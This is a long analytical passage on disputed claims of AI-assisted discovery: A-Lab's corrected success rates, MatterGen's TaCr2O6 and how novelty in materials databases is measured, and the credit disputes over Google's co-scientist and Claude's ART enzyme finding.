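Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the dispute, told Chemistry World that the approach was very interesting and deserved publication in a leading journal. She pointed out that many of A-Lab's supposedly different products had identical patterns, because they were variants of one compound with some atoms replaced. She said a knowledgeable person has to analyse the data until software can recognise such substitutions.

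### The correction

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper. The correction acknowledges concerns about both the identification of the compounds and their novelty. The team had refined the patterns again by hand, and reviewers had assessed the new analysis. It upheld 36 of 40 identifications and left the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could also explain their patterns.

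The forty-first compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, is no longer in the paper. It had been in A-Lab's training data by mistake, so it was not new even to the system. Leeman and colleagues had also traced its exact composition to a report from 1970.

Without this compound there are 57 targets, and the success rate is 63% instead of 71%. The share of successful recipes fell from 37% to 30%. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel" and is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The PubMed Central copy still has a one-line summary that credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

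| Count | Successes | Rate | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, November 2023 | 41 of 58 | 71% | A-Lab's analysis found the target |
| Leeman and colleagues, March 2024 | 3 of 58 | 5% | the compound has the predicted structure |
| Corrected paper, January 2026 | 36 of 57 | 63% | a manual analysis supports the target, ordered or partly disordered |

### Which compounds A-Lab made

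In the new analysis, Szymanski and colleagues compare each target with other known compounds that could explain the pattern. This answers one of the main criticisms, that A-Lab had looked only for confirmation. They say that in each of the 36 successes, they got a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. They also concede that many samples contain large amounts of other substances.

The gap between 63% and 5% exists partly because the two groups define success differently. In the corrected paper, a target counts as made if the product has the right composition and structure, even if some elements share positions at random. The disordered compound of tin, antimony and lead is a success by this definition, but Leeman and colleagues count it as a failure because the predicted crystal was ordered. For many of the compounds, the two groups could agree on what was in the sample and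 still count it differently.

Szymanski and colleagues defend their definition by pointing out that the standard calculations can only represent ordered crystals. But Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument in 2024, because ordered and disordered versions of a compound can differ in magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Someone who chose a target for the calculated properties of the ordered crystal might get a material that behaves differently. The looser definition is fair for testing whether robots can make a given composition, but success under it doesn't confirm the predicted structure.

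The groups still disagree about the samples with poor fits, which Leeman and colleagues suspect contain entirely different compounds. The manual analysis used the original X-ray measurements, which cannot settle every case. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, for example, ordering would add a peak at 9.3°, but A-Lab's measurements start at 10°. The calculated pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of Ni₂(PO₃)₄, a known compound without calcium. To find out whether calcium entered the crystal, someone would have to measure its composition or use another method, such as neutron diffraction.

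### Whether any of them were new

Szymanski and colleagues concede more about novelty in the correction. They say that readers misinterpreted their claims, and that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The original paper described the targets as "new to the lab", meaning absent from the data used to train the lab's recipe models. But in the same sentence, they wrote that 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports, to the best of their knowledge. They also described checking several experimental sources to verify each candidate's novelty. They were plainly claiming that most of the compounds were new to the published literature, so readers had good reason to interpret "novel" that way.

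The corrected text acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets, at least 25 according to a table in the new supplement. The original paper had allowed for six. The team's screening probably missed some of these reports because chemists often write a mixture as a formula with a variable. For instance, a search for the exact formula MgNi(PO₃)₄ can easily miss published work on the series Ni₂₋ₓMgₓP₄O₁₂, which has the same composition when *x* is 1.

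A-Lab still had to find recipes for compounds whose recipes it had not seen, so its 63% success rate is some evidence that it can plan and carry out a synthesis. Because chemists had already made many of the targets or very similar compounds, the rate is weaker evidence for another claim that remains in the corrected paper, that calculations can effectively identify compounds that chemists can make.

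A few may still be new to the literature, since the team found no earlier report of CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆ or KBaPrWO₆, all among the original 41 successes. But Leeman and colleagues dispute all three identifications. They consider the fits for KBaGdWO₆ and KBaPrWO₆ meaningless, and they see no proof that the CaNi(PO₃)₄ sample is anything other than the known nickel compound mixed with other substances.

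## MatterGen: a showcase compound from the training data, and how novelty is counted

MatterGen, which Microsoft announced in January 2025, generates crystals intended to have a property the user specifies, such as being hard to compress. GNoME, by contrast, altered known crystals, and A-Lab worked through a list of predicted ones. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported that a laboratory had made one of MatterGen's crystals, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and that its resistance to compression was within 20% of the target.

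Fifteen months later, Juelsholt (2026), a chemist at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the laboratory had made a variant of an oxide first described in 1971. The dispute is partly about one X-ray measurement and partly about what counts as a new material. The number of materials that count as new depends heavily on the test. In a 2026 comparison, at least 97.9% of MatterGen's crystals were new by one common test, and at most 8.2% by the most demanding one.

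### From a request to a crystal

MatterGen is a diffusion model, like many image generators, which learn to remove noise from pictures until they can turn pure noise into a new picture. MatterGen does something similar with unit cells. During training, the researchers gradually corrupted known crystals by shifting the atoms, distorting the cell and replacing elements with blanks, and a neural network learned to reverse these steps. To generate a crystal, MatterGen starts from a random cell and refines the elements, their positions and the shape of the cell together. The training data consisted of 607,683 calculated structures from the databases Materials Project and Alexandria.

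The researchers then trained the model further on crystals with known property values, so that it could respond to requests for particular values. For TaCr₂O₆, the property was the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. A material with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa) loses about 1% of its volume under a pressure of 2 GPa, or about 20,000 atmospheres.

Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate 8,192 candidates for each of four bulk modulus targets, from 50 to 200 GPa. Filters for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen left 75, and experts chose four to try to synthesize. Only the synthesis of TaCr₂O₆ succeeded. MatterGen had generated it for the 200 GPa target, and the ordered crystal's bulk modulus was 222 GPa according to density functional theory calculations.

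The measured value of 169 GPa also depends partly on a calculation. The researchers pressed a tiny tip into the sample to find its Young's modulus *E*, its stiffness in one direction. The standard conversion to a bulk modulus is *K* = *E* / (3(1 − 2*ν*)), where *ν*, Poisson's ratio, describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. They used a calculated ratio of 0.30. With a ratio of 0.28, the same measurement would give 154 GPa.

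Four measurements gave 158 ± 11 GPa, and the highest was 169 GPa. The researchers chose 169 as their best estimate because the powder sample probably contained gaps, which would make the material seem softer than it is. This is reasonable, but the claim of "within 20%" depends on it, since 169 is 15.5% below the target and 158 is 21% below.

### An oxide from 1971

MatterGen generated a crystal in which tantalum and chromium occupy separate positions in a regular sequence. In the crystal the laboratory made, the two metals share positions at random, as Zeni and colleagues themselves reported. Without the regular sequence, the crystal has the structure of rutile, a common titanium oxide in which each metal atom is surrounded by six oxygen atoms.

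Juelsholt compared it with TaCrO₄, an oxide that chemists reported in 1971. Its structure, published a year later, is also a rutile with the two metals mixed at random. TaCrO₄ contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium (Ta₀.₅₀Cr₀.₅₀O₂ per two oxygen atoms), while the laboratory's target had twice as much chromium as tantalum (Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂). The edges of the two unit cells differ by only 0.03% and 0.6%, and the oxygen positions match to within the measurement error once one of the cells is rotated by 90°.

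Tantalum and chromium form a rutile at any tantalum share from zero (pure chromium oxide, CrO₂) to about 65%. The target lies between two known members of this series. According to Juelsholt, nobody had reported its exact composition, so it could count as new to the published literature. But an expert would probably consider it a routine variant, like the predicted compounds in GNoME's list that differ only in the proportions of similar metals.

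### How much tantalum the sample contained

Juelsholt also doubts that the laboratory made the target composition. He repeated the Rietveld refinement, the fitting method at issue in the A-Lab dispute, on Microsoft's published X-ray data. Zeni and colleagues had found the target composition plus 2% by weight of chromium oxide (Cr₂O₃). Juelsholt's fit gives Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ and 10% Cr₂O₃.

The two fits differ in how much the atoms move. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which weakens the X-ray peaks, and a refinement allows for this with displacement parameters. In Microsoft's fit, these were zero, which is physically impossible because it means the atoms were motionless. This makes the calculated peaks too strong, and the fit can compensate by replacing some of the tantalum with chromium, which scatters X-rays more weakly because it has 24 electrons per atom instead of 73.

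To see how much his result depended on the displacement parameters, Juelsholt fixed them at eight values between 0.1 and 1.5 Å². His *Supporting Information for Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026) shows a tantalum share of 41% to 44% throughout, well above the target's 33%. He warns that his composition could still be wrong. He got realistic displacement values only by adding a correction for the X-ray instrument, whose details Zeni and colleagues had not described. He suggests measuring the sample again.

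If the laboratory mixed one tantalum atom with every two chromium atoms, as the target formula requires, any chromium missing from the main product must have ended up elsewhere. The main product's tantalum share would then be about 40% if the sample contained 10% Cr₂O₃ by weight, and 34% to 35% if it contained 2%. Each refinement is roughly consistent with its own by-product, so the amounts alone don't show which is right. But the impossible displacement values are evidence against Microsoft's refinement. The sample's composition was probably about halfway between the target and the 1971 oxide.

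Another measurement suggests that the sample was not simply the old oxide, TaCrO₄. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee had questioned whether the electric charges in TaCr₂O₆ could balance. They do if half the chromium ions have an uncommon charge of 4+, and the researchers then detected such ions in the sample. TaCrO₄ needs no 4+ ions, but in Juelsholt's composition about a quarter of the chromium ions would also have to be 4+.

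### Why the novelty check missed it

The details in Juelsholt's paper are less damning than its title, which states that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". The training data contained three calculated versions of TaCrO₄ in which tantalum and chromium had separate positions. The disordered compound from the 1970s was in the reference set, the larger collection that Microsoft used to check for novelty. MatterGen's output therefore had a new ratio of two metals that the training data already combined in the same basic structure, and was not a copy of a training example.

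Microsoft's check for novelty was stricter than most. In the first version of the paper, a crystal counted as new if it was missing from a set of ordered structures. A referee cited the criticism of A-Lab by Leeman and colleagues and called this definition "certainly not enough". Zeni and colleagues then added 117,652 disordered structures to the 850,384 ordered ones and wrote software to test whether two ordered crystals could be versions of the same disordered one.

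The software probably missed the link to TaCrO₄ because the proportions differ. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that crystals they count as distinct could be alloys of the same elements in different ratios. Juelsholt also suspects that MatterGen's check treats different choices of unit cell as different crystals. This seems a less likely cause, because even the standard matching software tries the possible choices.

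The reference set also had gaps. Another of the four compounds the laboratory tried to make, Cr₂MoO₆, passed as new although chemists had reported making it under high pressure in 1978. The main database of experimental structures did not include that report, and the researchers learned of it from a referee.

Juelsholt's weakest argument is that MatterGen missed a better material, TaCrO₄, which has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa. Microsoft wanted a new material, so its filter should have removed TaCrO₄ even if MatterGen had generated it. The gap between 181 and 169 GPa is also about as large as the uncertainty in Microsoft's measurements. Juelsholt treats the higher figure as proof of greater hardness, but a superhard material also needs a high resistance to shear, as Zeni and colleagues point out.

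Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, so his paper contains no reply from them. Microsoft's public announcement, *MatterGen* (2025), calls TaCr₂O₆ "a novel material", with the caveat that its metals are disordered. The page still had no correction in August 2026. Zeni and colleagues had been more modest during peer review, when they described the synthesis as a proof of concept and said they were not claiming that the material was useful.

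### When two crystals count as the same

Most developers of crystal generators check for novelty with StructureMatcher, a tool in a widely used software library. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (Negishi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. It first compares the chemical formulas of two crystals and counts them as different if the proportions of the elements differ. If the proportions match, it reduces both crystals to their smallest unit cells and tries to lay one over the other in every possible way. The crystals match if, in the best alignment, no atom is further from its counterpart than a set tolerance.

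The tool returns only yes or no, so it can't measure partial similarity. Zinc oxide and gallium nitride can have the same arrangement of atoms, but the tool treats them as no more alike than zinc oxide and bismuth telluride, which differ in both elements and arrangement. The tolerance can also make the number of unique crystals depend on the order in which the generator produces them. Crystal A may match B, and B may match C, while A and C are just too far apart to match. In the order A, B, C, only A counts as unique, but in the order A, C, B, both A and C count.

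In practice, the order makes little difference. When Negishi and colleagues shuffled 10,000 crystals from an older generator, CDVAE, the share of unique ones varied only between 99.40% and 99.47%. Comparing formulas matters much more. For each of the seven generators they tested, comparing formulas alone would have lowered the share of unique crystals by less than 12 percentage points. Most crystals therefore count as unique by formula alone, before the software compares any atomic positions.

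Developers usually report novelty as part of a "stable, unique, novel" score, the share of a generator's crystals that pass all three tests. In Microsoft's version, a crystal is stable if its calculated energy is at most 100 meV per atom above the convex hull. It is unique if it matches no other crystal from the same generator, and novel if it matches nothing in the reference set.

Whether a crystal counts as stable, unique or novel depends on how each is tested. Microsoft counts a crystal as stable if it is no more than 100 meV above the hull of known crystals. 75% of MatterGen's crystals meet that limit, but only 3% lie below the hull, which is closer to what GNoME's developers required. The looser limit is defensible because about a fifth of the experimentally made crystals in Materials Project are even further above the hull. TaCr₂O₆ itself is 24 meV above it. Uniqueness falls as a generator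 produces more crystals. All of MatterGen's first 1,000 were unique, but only 52% of 10 million were. To test novelty, Zeni and colleagues compared their crystals with about 968,000 others, while Negishi and colleagues used a training set of 27,136, so the same crystal can easily be novel in one test but not in the other.

A high novelty score may also mean that a model generates physically implausible crystals. Negishi and colleagues developed a graded measure of novelty to replace the yes-or-no test, and CDVAE ranked first on it. They found that this was largely because its crystals were implausible, so they recommend combining novelty with stability.

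### Nine sets of crystals and 55 databases

Song, Pang and Cheng (2026), in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*, tested how much the reference set and the matching rule affect the result. They merged 55 databases into one, MateriaViva, with 14.6 million distinct crystals. This was difficult because databases use different identifiers for the same crystal. For example, one structure of CaMg₂Sb₂ appears in 17 of the databases.

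The researchers then checked nine sets of structures: GNoME's, three from MatterGen, one from each of three other generators, and two simple baselines. They used four criteria, from strict to loose. A structure matches a recorded crystal if the two have

- the same structure, according to a fingerprint calculated from the arrangement of the atoms;
- the same composition and the same space group, meaning the same symmetry;
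- the same composition;
- the same pattern of proportions and the same space group, whatever the elements.

Under the loosest rule, table salt (NaCl) matches magnesium oxide (MgO), because both combine two elements in equal amounts with the same symmetry.

| Test | Share of each set that counts as new |
|---|---|
| No match by structure in Materials Project | 97.9–100% |
| No match by structure in any of the 55 databases | 70.8–96.7% |
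| No match by composition in any of the 55 databases | 0.2–91.0% |
| No match under any of the four criteria in the 55 databases | 45.0% for GNoME, 0–8.2% for the other sets |

Comparing structures with Materials Project alone is a common way to check for novelty, but by that test even random combinations of elements look almost entirely new. A developer who reports that 98% of a generator's crystals are missing from Materials Project has therefore shown very little. The test with all four criteria has the opposite weakness, since almost nothing passes except in GNoME's set. The sets differ most when the researchers compare compositions:

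| Set | What it contains | Compositions missing from all 55 databases |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME | predicted crystals, mostly altered versions of known ones | 91.0% |
| CDVAE | output of an earlier diffusion-based generator | 60.0% |
| MatterGen | crystals generated without a requested property | 34.0% |
| Ion exchange | a baseline that swaps ions in known compounds | 25.8% |
| Random enumeration | a baseline of random combinations | 16.7% |
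| FTCP | output of an earlier generator | 3.0% |
| CrystaLLM | output of a language model trained on crystal structures | 0.2% |

A small reference set can make crystals seem much more novel than they are. Only 11.8% of the crystals from CrystaLLM, a language model, have a composition recorded in Materials Project, but 99.8% have one recorded somewhere in the 55 databases. CrystaLLM also proposed fewer new compositions than the random baseline, which is a fair comparison because both sets contain only compounds of three elements. Of CrystaLLM's 500 crystals, 499 have a recorded composition, compared with 410 of the baseline's 492. However, 70.8% of CrystaLLM's crystals differ in structure from anything recorded.

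Much of GNoME's higher figure, 91.0%, may reflect the complexity of its compounds. Crystals with four or five elements make up 87.4% of GNoME's crystals but only 29.2% of the whole database. Four or five elements allow far more formulas than three, and databases cover only a small part of them, so a formula's absence is weaker evidence of novelty. Every new ratio of interchangeable metals also counts as a new composition, which was Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection to GNoME's list.

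### A-Lab's targets

Most of these comparisons leave out disordered crystals, because the fingerprint requires a definite element at every position. Song and colleagues therefore ran a separate check that included the compositions of disordered entries. This changed the share of new compositions by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of the nine sets.

For A-Lab's 58 targets, the effect was large. The team compared them only with experimental entries, since the targets came from Materials Project and would otherwise all have counted as known. Without disordered entries, 57 of the 58 compositions were missing from the experimental record. With them, the number fell to 36. (This has nothing to do with the 36 successful syntheses in A-Lab's corrected paper.)

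Chemists had already reported a compound with exactly the same composition for 21 targets, but only in disordered form. This agrees well with A-Lab's own correction, which lists earlier reports for at least 25 targets. A search that included disordered entries could have found many of these reports before the first experiment.

The nine sets probably changed so little because Song and colleagues also compared them with calculated crystals. These crystals include ordered versions of disordered compounds such as TaCrO₄, so the compositions are often already on record. The check would still miss a case like TaCr₂O₆, where the known compound has the same elements in a different ratio.

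### Are 55 to 100% of the structures "not new"?

Song and colleagues conclude in their abstract that 55–100% of the structures from such generators "are not new". These figures are the shares of each set that match a recorded crystal under at least one of the four criteria. GNoME's set has the lowest share, at 55%. Only 9.0% of its crystals have a recorded composition. Another 46.0% count as known under the loosest criterion, because a recorded crystal has the same pattern of proportions and the same symmetry.

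Two crystals can share both and still have their atoms in different places. Song and colleagues say so in the main text, where they describe these matches as an upper bound on how many crystals repeat a known structure type, but the abstract omits this caveat. Even a crystal that does repeat a known type can be a new compound. Magnesium oxide, for example, has the same structure type as table salt, so this rule would not count it as a discovery if table salt's structure were already known.

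A crystal can also count as "known" without anyone having made it. Only 357,127 of the 14.6 million crystals (2.4%) come from databases of experimental structures, and the rest are computational candidates. A match therefore usually shows only that somebody has calculated a similar crystal. The criteria don't include dates, so a generated crystal could count as known because of a calculation that another group added later.

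The composition figures are a better guide, but they can be wrong in both directions. A new crystal structure counts as known if its composition is already on record, even though the same composition can form different materials, as carbon does in diamond and graphite. A small change in the ratio of two similar metals, meanwhile, counts as new. The audit therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. About two-thirds of MatterGen's crystals and nearly all of CrystaLLM's have compositions already on record, and a check against Materials Project alone would miss many of them.

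### Known crystals as evidence

As with GNoME, matches with known crystals can still be evidence that the method works. In the experiment that produced TaCr₂O₆, 101 of MatterGen's candidates matched experimentally verified structures that were absent from its training data. Zeni and colleagues calculated the bulk modulus of 95 of them, and it differed from the requested value by 23 GPa on average. These results are stronger evidence than a single synthesis that MatterGen can generate real compounds with a requested property, though the bulk moduli were calculated rather than measured.

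Song and colleagues also tested whether generating crystals works better than searching through recorded ones. They used MatterGen to generate crystals with a target bulk modulus of 400 GPa and ranked the results with a prediction model. They used the same model to rank 13.5 million recorded crystals that had no bulk modulus on file, then checked the top 100 of each list with density functional theory. All 98 of the MatterGen crystals for which the calculation succeeded were mechanically stable and reached at least 250 GPa, compared with 55 of 94 recorded crystals.

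MatterGen was therefore more reliable, but its results were less varied. All 98 contained osmium, one of the rarest elements, and 80 had a composition already on record. The best recorded crystal also outperformed MatterGen's best, at 440 GPa against 401 GPa. Zeni and colleagues had reported a clearer advantage for MatterGen, which produced 106 new structures above 400 GPa against 40 from a search, but they used different candidates and a different threshold.

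At least 31 of the search's top 100 crystals already had a bulk modulus on file, under another entry that the fingerprint had failed to match. In a related search, the researchers identified ReN₂, a compound of rhenium and nitrogen, as a promising candidate. Chemists had already made it and measured its bulk modulus at 428 GPa, but none of the 55 databases contained the figure.

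## Two biology claims in which the system had been given part of the answer

A generated crystal isn't new if chemists have already made it. With two biology claims, people instead disagree about how much of the finding the AI contributed. Both findings may be sound, and nobody had published either in full before.

In February 2025, Google said that its AI co-scientist had explained how some pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A London laboratory had already solved this puzzle but had not yet published its solution. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses. A researcher in Copenhagen replied that he had been studying the same system for four years and had shared his findings with Claude. Judging such a claim requires knowing whether the finding is true, whether it was unpublished, and which inference the system made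 itself.

### The borrowed tails

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Many phages have a protein shell around their DNA, called a capsid, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and delivers the DNA into it. A given tail fits only certain bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of bacterial DNA that travel from cell to cell with the help of phages. These stretches carry genes for their own capsids but not for tails.

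*A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, the group's 2023 paper, explained where the tails come from, and its title contains half of the later answer. When a phage infects a cell that contains a cf-PICI, the cf-PICI's capsids take some of the phage's tails. This didn't explain why the same cf-PICIs turn up in several species, since most phages infect a narrow range of bacteria. In later experiments, the group found that the capsids can also leave the cell without a tail and pick one up outside, even one from a phage that infects another species. A capsid with such a tail can deliver its DNA to a new species.

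Before publishing this, Penadés's team gave the co-scientist a short background text and asked how the same cf-PICIs could exist in different species. The co-scientist is a set of AI agents, based on Google's language model Gemini 2.0, that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. After two days it returned five hypotheses. The top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages and so reach more hosts. Penadés told the BBC he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He also said the other four hypotheses made sense, and that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it.

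Google's announcement said the system had "independently proposed" the explanation, although it added that the experiments had come first and that the system could draw on decades of open literature. That literature included the 2023 paper, and New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the researchers had given it to the system. Penadés told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits," and said the system had put the bits together.

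The system could read that cf-PICIs steal tails and that tails determine the host, and the question stated that cf-PICIs occur in several species. It only had to infer that the tails come from the phages of more than one species. Penadés's group had missed this for some time because they assumed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage in the same cell. New Scientist suggested that the co-scientist may have found the answer because it overlooked this apparent limit. If so, the answer was still valuable, just as an outsider's naive question can help a laboratory, but it would not mean that the system had considered the limit and rejected it for a reason.

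The finding itself is well supported. The experiments and the comparison with the co-scientist appeared in the journal *Cell* later in 2025. The complete mechanism was unpublished when the system proposed it, so the system cannot simply have copied the answer.

Press reports contrasted the system's two days with the researchers' decade or so. This comparison is misleading because in that time the researchers also discovered the elements, wrote the papers that the system used, and did the experiments. Penadés also knew which of the five hypotheses was right, but a laboratory without his results would have had to test them.

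### A known enzyme and an unnoticed pattern

The Claude case began with a stronger claim. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Another passage, which PJ Media's *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026) quotes at length, says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "Claude-led discovery". Some news reports were more cautious, such as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

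The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a large database for "interesting new examples" of these enzymes. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention and covered 1.94 billion protein clusters. The agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them.

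One agent read the DNA next to an enzyme gene from a jumbo phage, which has an unusually large genome. It found a long row of evenly spaced repeats of about 200 letters each, and a neighbouring gene for an unknown protein. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature and reported the find. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the repeats separate short sequences that guide an enzyme to matching DNA.

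Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. It claimed only that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the repeats and the extra protein. Abby Korn, Jason Gill and two colleagues had published the genome of MarsHill, a phage from American pig farms, in September 2021, so the DNA that contains the repeats had been public for five years. According to Infobae's summary of Anthropic's study, the four researchers identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA that goes with it, but did not describe the repeats or the partner gene.

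The repeats are certainly real, since anyone can count them in the published genome. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two tests that give good evidence that cells also copy them into RNA. Anthropic's team first found many short RNAs from the repeats in data from a 2022 experiment, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that bacteria produced during infection by a phage called SA1. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli*, which also produced short RNAs.

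Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs or that the parts work together. "Novel enzyme system" is a generous description of a known enzyme gene with unexplained neighbours. Amodei went further, writing that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, though he told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing".

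### Four years of jumbotrons

On 27 September, Zimmer reported in The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes, which they called "jumbotrons", since 2022. Mestre said they had identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons.

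| Date | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Korn, Gill and colleagues | publish a jumbo phage genome and identify the enzyme, but not the repeats |
| 2022 | Mestre | finds the enzymes in jumbo phages |
| 2022 | another group | publishes the RNA data on phage SA1 |
| 2023 | ReNegade Therapeutics | files a patent that covers the enzymes and lists Mestre as a co-inventor |
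| by September 2025 | Mestre and colleagues | identify the repeats and the partner protein, by their own account, but don't publish them |
| spring 2026 | Anthropic | sets up its biology research group |
| 23 September 2026 | Anthropic | announces ART |
| 27 September 2026 | Mestre and Anthropic | he says that the systems are the same; Anthropic denies having trained Claude on users' conversations |
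| 11 October 2026 | Anthropic | posts its study on the preprint server bioRxiv |

The date of the bioRxiv posting comes from Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

Zimmer reports that The New York Times reviewed messages, figures and other material from Mestre, which seem to show he used Claude extensively in this research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had been discussing the enzymes with Mestre for years and that "many of us know about these systems". Mestre's claim to have known about the enzymes first is therefore credible, but outsiders can't compare the two findings in detail until he publishes.

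Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, which is compatible with Mestre's account. The repeats seem to have been new to the published literature but familiar to some specialists. Scientific priority usually goes to whoever publishes first, but "Claude appears to be the first to notice" is a claim about who noticed the repeats first. If Mestre's dates are right, that claim is wrong, even if Claude found the repeats without help from his work.

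### Did Mestre's work reach the agents?

Mestre was first concerned that Anthropic had used his conversations to train later models. The company replied that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biologists had no access to them. By October, Mestre preferred another explanation, telling CNN that more prior knowledge and human direction had probably gone into the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests (CNN's report appears in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He said he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also notes that there is no established evidence of this.

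One of Mestre's two reasons for suspicion was that the agents had found jumbotrons very quickly, although they are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence. But Anthropic's own tests suggest that a model can easily see the repeats if it reads the right stretch of DNA, so an agent that happened to read there could find jumbotrons quickly without inside knowledge. Infobae reports that the company gave the sequences to seven of its models. When the DNA was in the prompt itself, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When they had to open files with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of those attempts it never read enough DNA to see more than one repeat.

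His other reason was that the agents had retrieved the same 2022 data on phage SA1 that his group had analysed and discussed with Claude. This overlap is less striking if few such datasets exist, because anyone checking whether a jumbo phage's repeats produce RNA would look for one. Mestre conceded that "coincidences happen" and that people in the field do similar things.

Anthropic also repeated the whole search ten times with the same instructions, and none of the repeats found the array. If each run had a one-in-four chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen only about 6% of the time, so the chance was probably lower than one in four. A model that had learned about jumbotrons from Mestre's drafts might be expected to find them more often. The failures are therefore evidence against his first explanation, but only weak evidence, since training on a few documents might have had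 just a slight effect. They also suggest that the discovery was more a lucky find than something the system can do reliably.

It is harder to judge how much the human scientists contributed. Anthropic says its researchers provided only the initial instructions and the laboratory work. But they chose to look for reverse transcriptases and gave the agents five examples. Anthropic's September report did not include the exact prompts, according to Zimmer. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the study's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described the models as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Such experts know which enzymes are likely to be interesting, and could pass this on through a prompt even if they had never heard of Mestre's work.

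On the available evidence, an agent probably noticed the repeats by reading raw DNA, and it connected them with the enzyme and the neighbouring gene. That is a larger contribution than the co-scientist's, because nobody had told the agent there was a puzzle to solve at that spot. It is still unclear whether the prompt, the examples or the model's training made the agent more likely to look there.

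### Evidence that could settle the credit

Readers could answer most of the questions about human direction if they had the full prompts and logs. These should include the five example enzymes, any earlier versions of the prompt, and logs of the ten failed searches and the successful one. If the examples were close relatives of the jumbo phage enzymes, the scientists had narrowed the search considerably. Readers could also check the logs to see whether the agent examined this DNA during a routine pass through the candidates or picked it out for a reason it never explained.

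However, logs don't record what a model absorbed in training. Checking that would require a model whose training data ends before Mestre's group shared the repeats with Claude. If such a model identifies them just as often in the same DNA, his drafts weren't necessary for the discovery. Results for any of the seven tested models that are old enough would be especially informative. An independent auditor could also search the training data for Mestre's drafts by looking for "jumbotron" near "phage", since "jumbotron" normally refers to a giant stadium screen and the two words should rarely appear together by chance.

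A literature cutoff would be more useful for the co-scientist. Someone could ask it the same question without the 2023 paper, using a model and papers from before the answer became public. If it still proposed stolen tails, it made a larger inference than Penadés's description implies. If it needed the paper, it contributed only the short step from stolen tails to tails stolen from several species. Asking a current model with internet access would prove little, because the answer is now in *Cell*.

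Neither case included a proper comparison with people. Anthropic says that a search like Claude's can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, but that estimate of the time saved doesn't show who would notice the repeats. A fair test would give the same candidates and DNA to phage biologists who don't know the answer, and count how many report the array. For the co-scientist, the biologists would get the same background text and papers and propose five hypotheses. If most of them named the borrowed tails, the inference was routine for an expert with those inputs, and Penadés's group may have missed it only because of what they believed about tails.

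Until companies publish such evidence, researchers have to decide whether to trust them with unpublished work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster raised a similar concern in September 2026, after OpenAI claimed to have solved a problem he had been using its models to work on. OpenAI denied training the models on his conversations. Shipman said colleagues were asking whether Anthropic trains on their prompts, and Mestre is moving his projects to other models.

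## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: search with results that can be checked exactly

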